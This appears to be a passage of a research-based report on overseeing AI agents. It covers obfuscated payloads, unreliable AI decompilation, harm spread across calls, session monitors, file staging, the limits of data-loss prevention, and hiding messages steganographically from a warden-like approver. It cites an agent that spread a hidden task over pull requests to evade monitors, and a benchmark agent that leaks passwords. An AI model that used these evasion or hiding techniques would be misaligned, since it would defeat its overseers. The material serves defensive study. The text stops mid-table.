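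Analyzing obfuscated code can exhaust a budget before it fills the model's context window. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes an April 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a password from 20 increasingly obfuscated versions of a small compiled program without running them. It solved 8, but none of the most heavily obfuscated ones. Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failed attempts $4.83. At those averages, failures accounted for about three-quarters of the spending, and the total came to nearly $10 per solved version.

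Ten dollars is a small amount to spend investigating one suspicious program, but far too much to spend on every prompt in a session with hundreds of them. Newer models will probably solve more of these versions, and prices may fall. Some payloads will still exceed any budget, and failed attempts cost about twice as much as successful ones, so a checking tool needs a spending limit. When it reaches the limit, it should report "uninspectable" rather than guess.

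### Old ciphers and modern encryption

AI models have also broken ciphers that had gone unsolved for centuries. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours, and Church needed to know very little about codebreaking. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September.

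These successes don't mean that AI can read any encrypted file, because historical ciphers usually leave traces of the underlying language. The simplest kind replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, keys. That is too many to try by hand, but puzzle-solvers break such ciphers with pencil and paper because the most common symbol in an English message probably stands for "e".

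The designers of modern ciphers try to remove every pattern of this kind. If they succeed, an attacker can only try keys one after another. The shortest key for AES, the most widely used modern cipher, has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, which is hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

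Modern encryption more often fails because of how people use it than because the cipher is weak. Someone may choose a weak password or leave the key in the script that encrypted the file. The second program in the study by Doria and colleagues encrypted files with AES, but solvers could break the encryption because the program derived its keys weakly. When an agent wants to send encrypted data, the approver should therefore ask who has the key. If the agent created the key during the session, a tool may be able to use it to show the approver the content. If the agent used a recipient's public key, even the agent can't decrypt the result, because a public key can encrypt a message but not decrypt it. The approver then has to see the content before the agent encrypts it, or decide without seeing it.

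A short message can be impossible to decode with confidence even when the cipher is weak. Tomokiyo expects some old ciphers to remain unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. Shannon's theory gives a rough minimum length for a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. Identifying the right key among 26! possibilities takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits. Each letter of an English message supplies about 3.2 bits, because the solver can rule out keys that don't produce English. The solver therefore needs about 88 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28 letters. With fewer, several messages may make sense, and the solver can't tell from the text which one the sender wrote.

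### When the decoding may be wrong

People also dispute some of the new solutions. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. One reader soon linked to a claimed refutation, and another pointed to a claim that the cipher does not appear in the original book of 1653. Neither comment shows that the solution is wrong, but a model can produce a fluent decoding that is wrong, so someone has to check it. Church spent several evenings checking his solution and then asked Tomokiyo to verify it.

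The same problem arises with compiled programs. Traditional decompilers leave visible placeholders for what they can't determine. Ghidra, for example, writes `undefined4` for a four-byte value of unknown type. AI decompilers produce clean, natural-looking code but sometimes fill the gaps with invented details.

In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) measured how often AI decompilation changes a program's behaviour. They ran original functions and versions decompiled by eight AI systems on the same inputs. Of the decompiled functions that passed every test supplied with the existing benchmarks, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on other inputs, and the figure reached 13% for one system. One function passed all ten of its supplied tests but returned (8, −2) on another input, where the original returned (12, 6).

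On functions from real software libraries, the strongest model for tidying up Ghidra's output raised the share that could be recompiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%.

Liu and colleagues also tested functions with known security flaws. For some systems, up to a tenth of the decompiled versions no longer crashed where the original did. An approver who read one of those versions would see code without the flaw and might approve a program that had it. With Ghidra's placeholders, the approver would at least know which parts to doubt.

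A decoding is therefore more useful to an approver if someone can check it. Encoding `echo hello` again gives the string the agent sent, which proves that the decoding was right. For decompiled code, tests can reveal that it behaves differently from the original program but can't rule that out, and by Rice's theorem no tool can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. An uncertain decoding is more useful as a reason to refuse than as a reason to approve. If it shows the program uploading a file of passwords, the approver can refuse, and a decoding error would at worst block one harmless action. But when it shows nothing harmful, the decoder may have left out or rewritten the harmful part.

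An approver can often review a compiled program without decoding it, because a coding agent that has just built a program usually still has the source code. A checking tool can compile that source again and compare the result with the agent's file byte for byte. This requires the same compiler and settings, and a build process that gives identical output every time, which not all projects have. If the files match, the approver can read the actual source instead of an approximation reconstructed from the compiled file.

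## Actions spread over several calls

An approver can see every payload in plain text and still be unable to judge it, because some harms come from a combination of calls. Suppose an agent adds the line `echo hello` to build.sh, the script that turns a project's source code into a finished program. The edit itself prints nothing. Twenty calls later, the agent runs `bash build.sh`, which prints "hello". The approver saw an edit to a text file in the first call and only the script's name in the later one, much like the players who approved `npm run analyze` in Wauters' game. If the added line had deleted a folder instead, a careful approver might have caught it in the edit, but the prompt for the later call would have looked the same.

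*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) defines this kind of harm for personal data. Each step is lawful on its own, the harm requires all the steps, and the whole chain moves information out of the setting where someone shared it, in a way that harms that person. Cumulative risk differs because each step adds some danger that a reviewer could notice. A reviewer who clears any single step in a compositional case is right about that step, so reviewing single calls more carefully doesn't help. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that controls on single steps are less effective against compositional harm than against any other outcome it covers.

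### Three ways a sequence can mislead

The build script has a deferred effect: one call changes something that acts later. Sometimes a later call, such as `bash build.sh`, gives the approver a second chance. But if the agent edits a file that the computer reads at startup, the effect occurs when the user next starts the computer, with no second call to approve. For this reason, the model approver described in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is instructed to look for commands that set up behaviour for a later build, install or startup.

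An agent can also assemble content over several calls, and often does so for ordinary reasons when writing long files. If one call writes `echo` to a file and the next adds `hello`, neither approval prompt shows the full command. The approver needs to see the whole file as it will be after the call, not just the piece that the call adds.

Small disclosures can add up too. Suppose one of a company's 1,024 employees has made an anonymous complaint, and an agent answers an outsider's yes-or-no questions about that person. If each answer rules out half of the remaining employees, ten answers identify the person without giving a name, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests a similar situation in which several agents each hold a harmless-looking table, such as one that matches ID numbers to names and another that matches the same numbers to products. Anyone who gets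 answers from both agents can work out facts about a person that neither agent disclosed.

### What checkers catch with one step and with all of them

For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 tasks whose steps look acceptable one by one but are harmful together. They tested four guard models, which are small classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. Given only the first step of each task, the classifiers flagged 0.9% to 4.1% of tasks. Given all the steps together, they flagged 15.3% to 27.0%. They read descriptions of the steps, not real calls, so these figures don't show what the classifiers would catch in an agent's log.

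Feng and colleagues also ran the tasks with real agents and used a stronger model to judge the results. With IFlow, one of the agent programs, the judge found harm in 23.5% of runs after the first step and 67.6% after the third. So in most of the harmful runs, an approver would have had little to find at the first step.

General-purpose models make better monitors than these classifiers. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied users who split a harmful request into innocent-looking ones. The harm here comes from the user, so the approver would have to be someone else, but the monitor still has to connect the steps. Gemma 4, a small open model, caught 78% of the harmful conversations when it was given only the agent's current message and 96% when it was given the full history. In both cases it was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless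 conversations.

A warning also has to come at a useful time. Pramod and colleagues count a first warning as timely if it comes between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the call that completes the harm. In one of the benchmark's examples, the agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to an outsider at message 68. A warning at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything harmful, and one at message 71 would be too late.

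| What the monitor saw and judged | Harmful conversations caught | First warning timely |
|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 78% | 33% |
| Full history, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| Full history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked from the history | 93% | 50% |

Almost all of the mistimed warnings came too early, often during preparatory steps. The 17% partly reflects how warnings were scored, because that monitor often reacted to the user's message just before the agent committed to anything. Even so, an approver who gets an early warning must judge an action that may be harmless in itself. A single model wrote both the agent's side of every conversation and the tools' replies, so the percentages may not apply to real sessions.

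### Session histories and their length

The obvious remedy, giving the approver the whole history, requires a lot of reading. *AgentTrust* (2026) puts a typical Claude Code session at more than 100,000 tokens. If a session has 200 calls that add 500 tokens each, a model approver that rereads everything before each decision has to process 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 10,050,000 tokens, about a hundred times the length of the session. A person would have to read roughly 75,000 words, which takes about five hours at 250 words a minute, to go through the session once.

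*AgentTrust* avoids some of this overhead by comparing the order of an agent's calls with seven known dangerous chains, such as the steps of a typical data theft. It can raise an alarm when only part of a chain has appeared, but harm that follows another pattern won't match. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that can classify a session only once it is complete, so it suits later investigation but can't stop a call.

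People who have a full record often don't read all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent that recorded its steps in detail. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed.

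Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried other displays. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks differed between displays. In a final study, a new interface based on that list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. Each study had only 12 participants and concerned honest mistakes, but a harmful sequence of reasonable-looking steps would probably be at least as hard to recognise.

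### VibeTrace's display of a whole run

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, had more success with VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. Each user request has its own tab, each subtask has a card, and each action is a point on the card with an icon for its type. Points are larger for actions that took longer and red for actions that failed. Selecting a point brings up the original record. If the agent went wrong, the user can start a new branch from an earlier action and keep the work done before it.

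In an online study, 20 people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with VibeTrace and five with a coding agent's ordinary text log. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log, and their average time per question fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds.

The participants answered questions about what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it. No one had to decide whether to approve a harmful action. This matters because the red marks help people find failures, but every call in a harmful sequence may succeed. The participants also had a specific question about each run. When eight experienced users tried VibeTrace on longer tasks, they used the overview to find a part that interested them and didn't follow the whole run. This is sensible, but an approver has to know which part deserves attention.

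Software can suggest which decisions an approver should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to group a session's records by activity, linking each request to the agent's actions and response. The paper tests whether models can use these groups to find a decision the user later objected to, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The grouping improved the score for seven of eight models, but none scored above 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an approver who checked only the suggested decisions would miss many that mattered.

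### Provenance records

A provenance record stores where a file came from, so the approver of a later call doesn't have to search the history for it. Weng's prototype does this for files that an agent writes, builds or downloads. In the build example, it would work in three steps:

1. When the agent edits build.sh, the prototype analyses the new content and stores its verdict.
2. When the agent runs `bash build.sh`, the prototype looks up that verdict. If the content was harmless, the command runs without another prompt.
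3. If the content had come from the internet, the file would have kept a "remote" mark, and the prompt would have warned that the command runs code from the network.

If the prototype doesn't know a file's origin, it marks the action uninspectable. The records can save the approver a prompt in the harmless case and connect the two calls in the risky one. Similar labels can also restrict where data may go without anyone having to read the data.

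A stored verdict applies only to the content the tool analysed. If another program changes build.sh between the two calls, the verdict is out of date, so the tool should check that the file hasn't changed before relying on the verdict. The prototype also trusts programs that the agent builds locally, even though a build can download other people's code. Weng's two large tests used single commands, so their results don't show how well the records work over a session.

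### Running totals

A record of a file's origin is little help with the anonymous complaint, where the danger lies in how much the agent has already disclosed. Limiting each message doesn't solve this either. In that example each answer reveals one bit, so a limit of one bit per message would let all ten through. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes a more general version of the argument for agents that pass their work along a chain. It measures how much an agent's output O reveals about its secret S by their mutual information, I(O; S), and gives each agent *i* a limit:

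I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

Even if every agent stays within its leakage limit εᵢ, the chain can leak much more than expected from the individual limits, because later agents reuse and transform earlier agents' output.

A tool can instead keep a running total across calls. If it stopped the agent after five answers about the complaint, 1,024 ÷ 2⁵ = 32 possible employees would remain. Real disclosures seldom halve the group exactly, and the tool can't track what the recipient has learned elsewhere. A more practical tool would list which facts about each person the agent has sent to each recipient, and the approval prompt could show that list next to the new message.

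An alarm based on a running total may have to go off early. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) counts the protected values that agents disclosed over 970 runs while an adversary observed them. The average rose from 0.02 per run after one turn to 0.32 after 20. Of the 311 disclosures, 188 came in the second and third turns, or 94 per turn. Another 69 came between turns 10 and 20, or about seven per turn. An alarm that went off only after a long build-up would have come too late for most of the disclosures.

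Running totals can track suspicious signs as well as data. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Monitors that were just given more history missed it, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. But a tool can total only what passes through it, and *Beyond Disclosure* points out that the hard cases are those in which no single company holds all the pieces.

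### Staging areas and YoloFS

A staging area keeps an agent's changes apart from the user's real files until the user has reviewed them together. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built as a layer between the agent and the computer's normal file storage:

1. The agent runs a command, and YoloFS puts any changed files in a separate store. To the agent, the changes look real.
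2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot.
3. At the end of the session, the user sees the overall changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

If the agent wrote a file in nine pieces, this review shows only the finished file. If the agent edited a build script and then ran it, the review shows the edit together with any files the build changed. The user still has to recognise changes that take effect later, because an edited startup file looks like any other edit until the computer restarts.

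YoloFS prompts the user before a program opens a protected file, because discarding an agent's changes can't undo its having read a password. The prompt names the file. The user can answer for that one attempt or set a rule for the file that applies to any command that tries to open it.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in one task. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for a normal part of publishing the program.

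The real files were safe in all 11 tasks because the damaging changes in those three still needed the user's approval. A user could have rejected them, but no people took part, so the test doesn't show whether one would have. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Codex, using its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 interruptions. These averages count only the times the agent had to wait for the user, so they exclude the final review, which could be long. In a speed test, YoloFS took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files from work on the Linux kernel, but no one could read a list of that many files.

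Staging also works only for changes that the system can hold back. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% involved overwriting or deleting files, and 17% involved leaking secrets. A user can discard staged file changes after a combined review, but can't recall a password that the agent has already sent. The approver therefore has to judge an email, upload or payment before it goes out, and the approval prompt for that action needs to include any relevant history or running total.

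## What data-loss prevention can and cannot inspect

Companies were checking outgoing emails and uploads long before AI agents could send any. Many use data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing or stored data and blocks or reports sensitive content. Like an approver, DLP software has to judge from a message's content whether it may be sent. Vendors publish lists of what their products can't read, and these lists help show how much an approver could learn from an automatic check.

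*Data Loss Prevention* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes DLP products that run on devices, on networks and in cloud services. Software on a laptop can detect an employee copying a file to a USB stick, and can read the file before anyone encrypts it. Software on a network can inspect only the traffic that passes through it, and must decrypt most web traffic to read it. Software in a cloud service can check files that have been stored for years.

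### How a file gets a verdict

Suppose an agent attaches a spreadsheet to an email, and one cell contains the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111. A typical DLP product handles the attachment in four steps:

1. It identifies the type of file.
2. It extracts the text, which may require unpacking an archive or recognising letters in an image.
3. It compares the text with the company's rules.
4. It lets the email go, records it, warns the sender, blocks the email or holds it for a person to approve.

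If the second step fails, the third has no input. Products differ in what they can extract. Microsoft's *Purview* (2024) announced that the company's DLP software would read over 100 file types on Windows devices, up from about 40. Cisco Umbrella's *Supported File and Form Types* specifies at least 300 dots per inch and 10-point type for reading text in an image, so the product may miss words in a blurry scan. Gmail's DLP scans messages and attachments but not linked pages, according to Google's *View DLP content and rule size limits*. A link is a little like `bash greet.sh` in that the content that matters is stored elsewhere.

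The fourth step sometimes involves a human approver. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* describes a rule that forwards an outgoing email to the sender's manager and sends it only if the manager approves.

### The Luhn check

Searching for 16 digits in a row would find card numbers, but it would also find order numbers and serial numbers. Microsoft's *Credit card number* therefore requires a number of 14 to 19 digits to pass the Luhn check, a piece of arithmetic that card companies build into their numbers:

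1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

For the number in the spreadsheet:

- the digits: 4 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
- after doubling: 8 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1
- the total: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30, so the number passes

If someone mistyped the last digit as 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. But for any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so a random 16-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing. A company that sent 5,000 random 16-digit order numbers a day would send about 500 that looked like card numbers.

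Microsoft's detector reduces these false alarms by looking for supporting evidence within 300 characters of the number. Microsoft's *Customize a built-in sensitive information type* explains that a real card number usually has certain keywords or an expiry date nearby. The detector also ignores numbers reserved for testing. The number in the spreadsheet is a well-known test number, and *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check*, also from Microsoft, uses it as an example of what to exclude. A well-tuned product would therefore let the email through.

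Some companies now design their secrets to be easy to detect. In April 2026, Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention* (2026) added detection for a new format of the company's own access tokens, which start with a fixed prefix such as `cfut_` and end with a 32-bit checksum. This detection doesn't match tokens in the old format. A random string with the right prefix would pass the checksum about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so the software needs no other evidence to identify a token. A person looking at the same token would see only random characters after the prefix.

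### Matching records, documents and topics

Exact data matching looks for particular card numbers rather than anything that fits the pattern of one. The company gives the software a list of its real customer records, usually as hashes, which are hard-to-reverse codes computed from each value. The software hashes the values it finds in outgoing files and looks for matches. An order number that happens to pass the Luhn check won't match unless it is also a customer's card number, but the software can't recognise a record that isn't on the list.

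Document fingerprinting works on longer texts, such as contracts and medical forms. In a simple version, the software hashes every short run of words in a sample document. If an outgoing file contains 80 of the sample's 100 runs, it is an 80% match. Cloudflare lets companies choose the percentage that triggers an alarm. Microsoft's version needs a template of at least 256 characters and can't detect sensitive information in password-protected files, image-only files, or files over 4 MB, according to its *Implement document fingerprinting*.

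All three methods depend on particular characters or words. A learned category instead uses a model to classify text by its meaning. Since June 2026, Cloudflare's customers have been able to describe a topic in ordinary language, such as confidential merger discussions, and detect paraphrases that never use the word "merger" or name the companies. So far this works only on prompts that people send to four AI products, including ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a hash comparison, which finds only exact matches, the model can also misclassify innocent text.

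### Limits that vendors document

Reading every byte of every file would be slow and expensive, so data-loss prevention (DLP) software limits the size of the files it processes. Broadcom's *Maximum Size for File Processing in DLP* explains how customers can raise the 30 MB default in its Symantec software, but warns that this can cause resource problems. Skyhigh Security's *DLP File Processing* describes a higher limit that comes with a paid plan. Cisco's *Supported File and Form Types* also lists a limit on how many files the software will open inside another file.

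| Product | Largest file | Text it checks | Archives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, in Chrome | 50 MB | The first 10 MB | 1,000 files in a zip |
| Microsoft, on users' devices | 64 MB, or 256 MB if compressed | 4 MB; the platform's general limit is 2 MB | Five minutes of extraction |
| Cisco Secure Access | 50 MB | Plain text | 100 files, up to 10 levels deep |
| Broadcom's Symantec DLP | 30 MB by default | The first 30 MB, where possible | Unpacks them and applies the limit to each file |
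| Skyhigh Security, for approved cloud apps | 50 MB, or 250 MB on a paid plan | The first 30 MB, for keywords and identifiers | Not given |

Most of these pages are undated, and vendors change their limits. In March 2026, for example, Cloudflare began scanning zip files piece by piece as they arrive, which removed its limits on their size.

Ten megabytes of plain text is about 1.7 million words, so hardly any letter or report will exceed Google's limit, but database exports and program logs often will. A partial scan works well on an export with a card number in every row, because the first few rows will trigger an alarm. It is much less reliable on a long log that contains a single password.

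Forcepoint's *File Size Limits* states that for some types of file over 100 MB, the software checks only the name, the size and a fingerprint of the first and last 5 MB. The fingerprint has to match exactly, so the software can recognise a copy of a file that the company has registered, but nothing new. An older manual from Websense, as Forcepoint was then known, adds that when the time for analysis runs out, the software returns the best answer it has and acts on it. A "nothing found" result could then mean that the software found nothing in the part it had time to read.

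### Ways that content escapes inspection

MITRE also publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used in real attacks. The entries most relevant to hidden content are *Data Encoding* (2017), *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), the part of *Data Obfuscation* (2020) on steganography, and *Archive Collected Data* (2020), which covers compression and encryption. Together, these techniques can defeat text extraction, rule matching and limits on transfer size.

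| ATT&CK category | What the inspector receives | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Data Encoding | The data in other symbols | Matching, unless a decoder runs first |
| Archive Collected Data (compression) | A packed file | Extraction, if the software can't open the format or reaches a limit |
| Archive Collected Data (encryption) | A file it can't open without a key | Extraction |
| Data Transfer Size Limits | Small pieces | Any threshold that applies to one transfer at a time |
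| Data Obfuscation: Steganography | An ordinary-looking cover | Extraction, which returns the cover and no sign of anything else |

Encoding is the easiest of these to deal with. The base64 version of the card number in the spreadsheet contains no digits, so a rule that looks for digits finds nothing, but the software can decode it exactly and run the rule again. MITRE notes that DLP may still recognise the type of a compressed or encrypted file from its header, but neither the file type nor high entropy reveals whether the content is secret.

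Steganography is harder to inspect. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* describes it as not easy to prevent, and as difficult to detect unless the hiding process leaves a known trace.

One response to data leaving in small pieces is to keep a running total of it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured data that AI agents send out and that per-request checks miss.

MITRE's entry on DLP lists the techniques that DLP helps against, including uploads through a web browser and copying to USB devices. None of the categories in the table is on that list. For encoding, splitting and steganography, MITRE recommends network intrusion prevention, which looks for the signatures of known malware. This will often be little help with an agent, because an agent can encode, split and send files using the same standard tools as everyone else on the network.

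### False alarms and missed data

Independent measurements of DLP products' detection and false-alarm rates are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from intrusion detection, where researchers have been comparing products on shared test data since 1998. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of that work, concludes that hundreds of false alarms a day make a system almost unusable even if it detects attacks well. Analysts stop believing the alerts and spend hours dismissing them.

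As with approval prompts, even a low error rate produces many false alarms when nearly everything checked is harmless. If a company sends 50,000 harmless files a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of them, the analysts get 500 false alarms a day.

Vendors reduce false alarms partly by narrowing what their tools detect. In July 2026, Cloudflare stopped flagging source code inside chat messages and documents, and now looks only for whole source files of at least 500 characters. Its detector for personal records, added in April, requires at least three different kinds of personal data close together, so a lone passport number doesn't trigger it. Both changes are reasonable for a company whose analysts are overwhelmed, but an agent that pasted a short piece of confidential source code into a message would get past the first rule. Cloudflare doesn't give figures for how much either rule misses.

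A company can partly measure what its data-loss prevention software misses. In August 2026, Cloudflare added a tool that runs its detectors on a sample file without sending the file anywhere else on the network. If a company put one made-up customer record in each of 200 typical files and the software found 150 of the records, the company could estimate that the software misses about a quarter of such records in similar files. It would learn little about how often the software misses records that someone is trying to hide.

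### Blocking or escalating what the software cannot scan

When a scan fails, the company can let the file through or stop it, which engineers call failing open and failing closed. Cisco offers a setting that blocks uploads over 50 MB, which its DLP can't scan. Google lets administrators choose whether Chrome allows or blocks password-protected files. Since February 2025, Cloudflare has let customers block password-protected documents and archives that won't open. Microsoft's *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention fails to scan* describes three options on users' devices, which are to record the attempt, block it, or block it unless the user overrides the block.

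None of these settings helps if the software doesn't report that the scan failed. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that DLP for its email service would be able to detect timeouts, overloads and other scanning errors that it had not previously detected. A harmful email that got through because of such an error, with no warning or label to show that the check had failed, would be a silent pass. The new feature is off by default. Microsoft tells customers to expect more alerts if they turn it on, and its sample rules only record these errors.

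Failing closed leads to false blocks, often of files that people have protected for good reason. A rule against encrypted attachments would stop an accountant from emailing encrypted payslips, but it would let an unencrypted list of salaries through if no other rule matched it. Blocks can also be confusing. Broadcom's *You are not seeing DLP incidents for large files uploaded via ZTNA* describes uploads that never arrive, although the DLP software shows no record of blocking them. Only the console of a different product shows that the file was too large to scan.

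Blocking uninspectable content could be much more disruptive when applied to agents' commands. Weng's prototype marked 87% of everyday example commands uninspectable, so a rule that blocked all such commands would stop most ordinary work.

Escalation avoids some of these false blocks by handing the decision to a person. A manager can't read an encrypted file either, but may know that the payslips go to the same payroll company every month, or can ask the accountant for the password. This works for two requests a week, but at fifty a day the manager would probably start rubber-stamping them, as AWS warns.

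### Rebuilding files from their safe parts

Content disarm and reconstruction doesn't try to decide whether a file is harmful. It takes the file apart and makes a new one:

1. The software splits the file into its parts. A Word document might contain text, a photograph and a macro, which is a small program stored in the document.
2. It keeps only the kinds of parts that the company allows, such as text and pictures.
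3. It builds a new document from those parts and sends that instead.

The macro disappears whether or not it was malicious. No one has to work out what it does, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

Some files stop working when the software rebuilds them. A spreadsheet that relies on macros may be useless without them, and saving a photograph again can reduce its quality. A digital signature on the original document won't match the rebuilt version. The software can't take apart an encrypted file without the key, and a compiled program consists mostly of the executable code that the software would remove.

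Companies mainly use this method to keep malware out. In outgoing files, it can remove comments, earlier versions and other content the sender may have forgotten, and it may damage a message hidden in a picture without detecting it. But it would leave the card number in the spreadsheet, because that is ordinary visible text, so the company would still need DLP to find it.

HAR files are recordings of web traffic that engineers share when looking for a fault, and they often contain login credentials. Since March 2026, Cloudflare's customers have been able to block uploads of these files and send the user to a tool that cleans them. The cleaned file carries a marker, and Cloudflare's software lets it through if no one has changed it since. The engineer can still share the recording, which a false block would prevent, but someone must work out in advance which parts of the format are safe.

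### What an approver can take from DLP

Microsoft's data-loss prevention software separates files it couldn't scan from files it scanned only in part, and an approval prompt could do the same. An approver who saw "Password-protected, not checked" could ask the agent for the password, while one who saw "checked the first 10 MB of 38 MB" could ask for a smaller file. With a single green tick for everything that didn't trigger a rule, the approver wouldn't see either problem.

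Exact matching should suit agents particularly well because a developer's computer usually has only a modest number of keys and passwords, many of them in known files, while a company may have millions of customer records. A checking tool could compare each outgoing payload with those keys and passwords and identify any match to the approver without showing the whole secret. Cloudflare's logs once hid matches so thoroughly that analysts had trouble telling real ones from false alarms. Since April 2026, companies have been able to show a quarter of each match, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number.

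The client that runs an agent also has an advantage over network DLP, because it can inspect a file before the agent compresses or encrypts it. If the agent packs a project folder and uploads the archive, the client can scan the folder, but it then has to confirm that the archive contains only the files it scanned.

DLP detects sensitive content, but many harmful actions don't contain any. A command that deletes a folder contains no card number and sends no data out, so even a perfect DLP product would allow it. DLP can also block legitimate actions. An agent buying a train ticket has to send the user's card number to the railway company, and a rule against sending card numbers would block the purchase. Whether the disclosure is proper depends on where the number is going and what the user asked for. Limits on destinations can address the first of these without reading the payload.

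Override rules also need to change for agents. Microsoft's *document fingerprinting* suggests that companies can let some departments override a warning if they give a business justification. This is reasonable when the sender is an employee who can be held accountable for the reason they give. But an agent could write a fluent justification for almost anything, so the override has to belong to the user or someone else who didn't propose the action.

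## Why hidden messages can be undetectable in principle

DLP software does not flag a secret hidden inside an ordinary-looking email. Better software or a more attentive approver would catch some carelessly hidden messages. But researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a message can be hidden in text without leaving any trace that a reader or program could find. Language models have made some of those assumptions more realistic.

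### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons posed the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells, usually called Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letter, and the warden reads every letter. The warden will end the correspondence if anything looks like a code, so encryption alone is useless to them. They must hide their messages in letters that look like any other prisoner's.

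Simmons had a practical reason to care about hidden messages. Anderson explains in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to count missiles without revealing the missiles' locations. Each side had to make sure that the other's equipment couldn't secretly send the locations along with the count.

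| In the prison | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Alice, who writes the letters | The agent |
| Bob, who receives them | Whoever receives the agent's email |
| The warden | The approver, or DLP software |
| An innocent letter | An ordinary email (the cover) |
| A letter with an escape plan hidden in it | An email with a hidden message (the stegotext) |
| A secret that Alice and Bob share | A key or method that the approver doesn't know |

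The comparison isn't exact, because the warden has good reason to suspect these two prisoners, while most agents' emails are probably innocent.

### Relative entropy and ε-security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden has a letter and must decide whether it came from a prisoner who was hiding something. In Cachin's definition, first presented in 1998, a scheme is ε-secure if

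D(P_cover ‖ P_stego) = Σ P_cover(x) × log₂ [P_cover(x) / P_stego(x)] ≤ ε

- x is one possible message, and Σ means adding the results for all possible messages.
- P_cover(x) is the probability that the sender writes x when hiding nothing.
- P_stego(x) is the probability that the sender writes x when hiding something.
- The logarithm is zero if x is equally likely in both cases, and further from zero the more x favours one of them.
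- D is the relative entropy, measured in bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest difference that the scheme allows.

Suppose an agent normally ends half its emails with "Thanks" and half with "Regards". A poorly designed scheme for hiding messages in that choice makes it write "Thanks" three times out of four.

| Sign-off | Hiding nothing | Hiding something | Contribution to D |
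|---|---|---|---|
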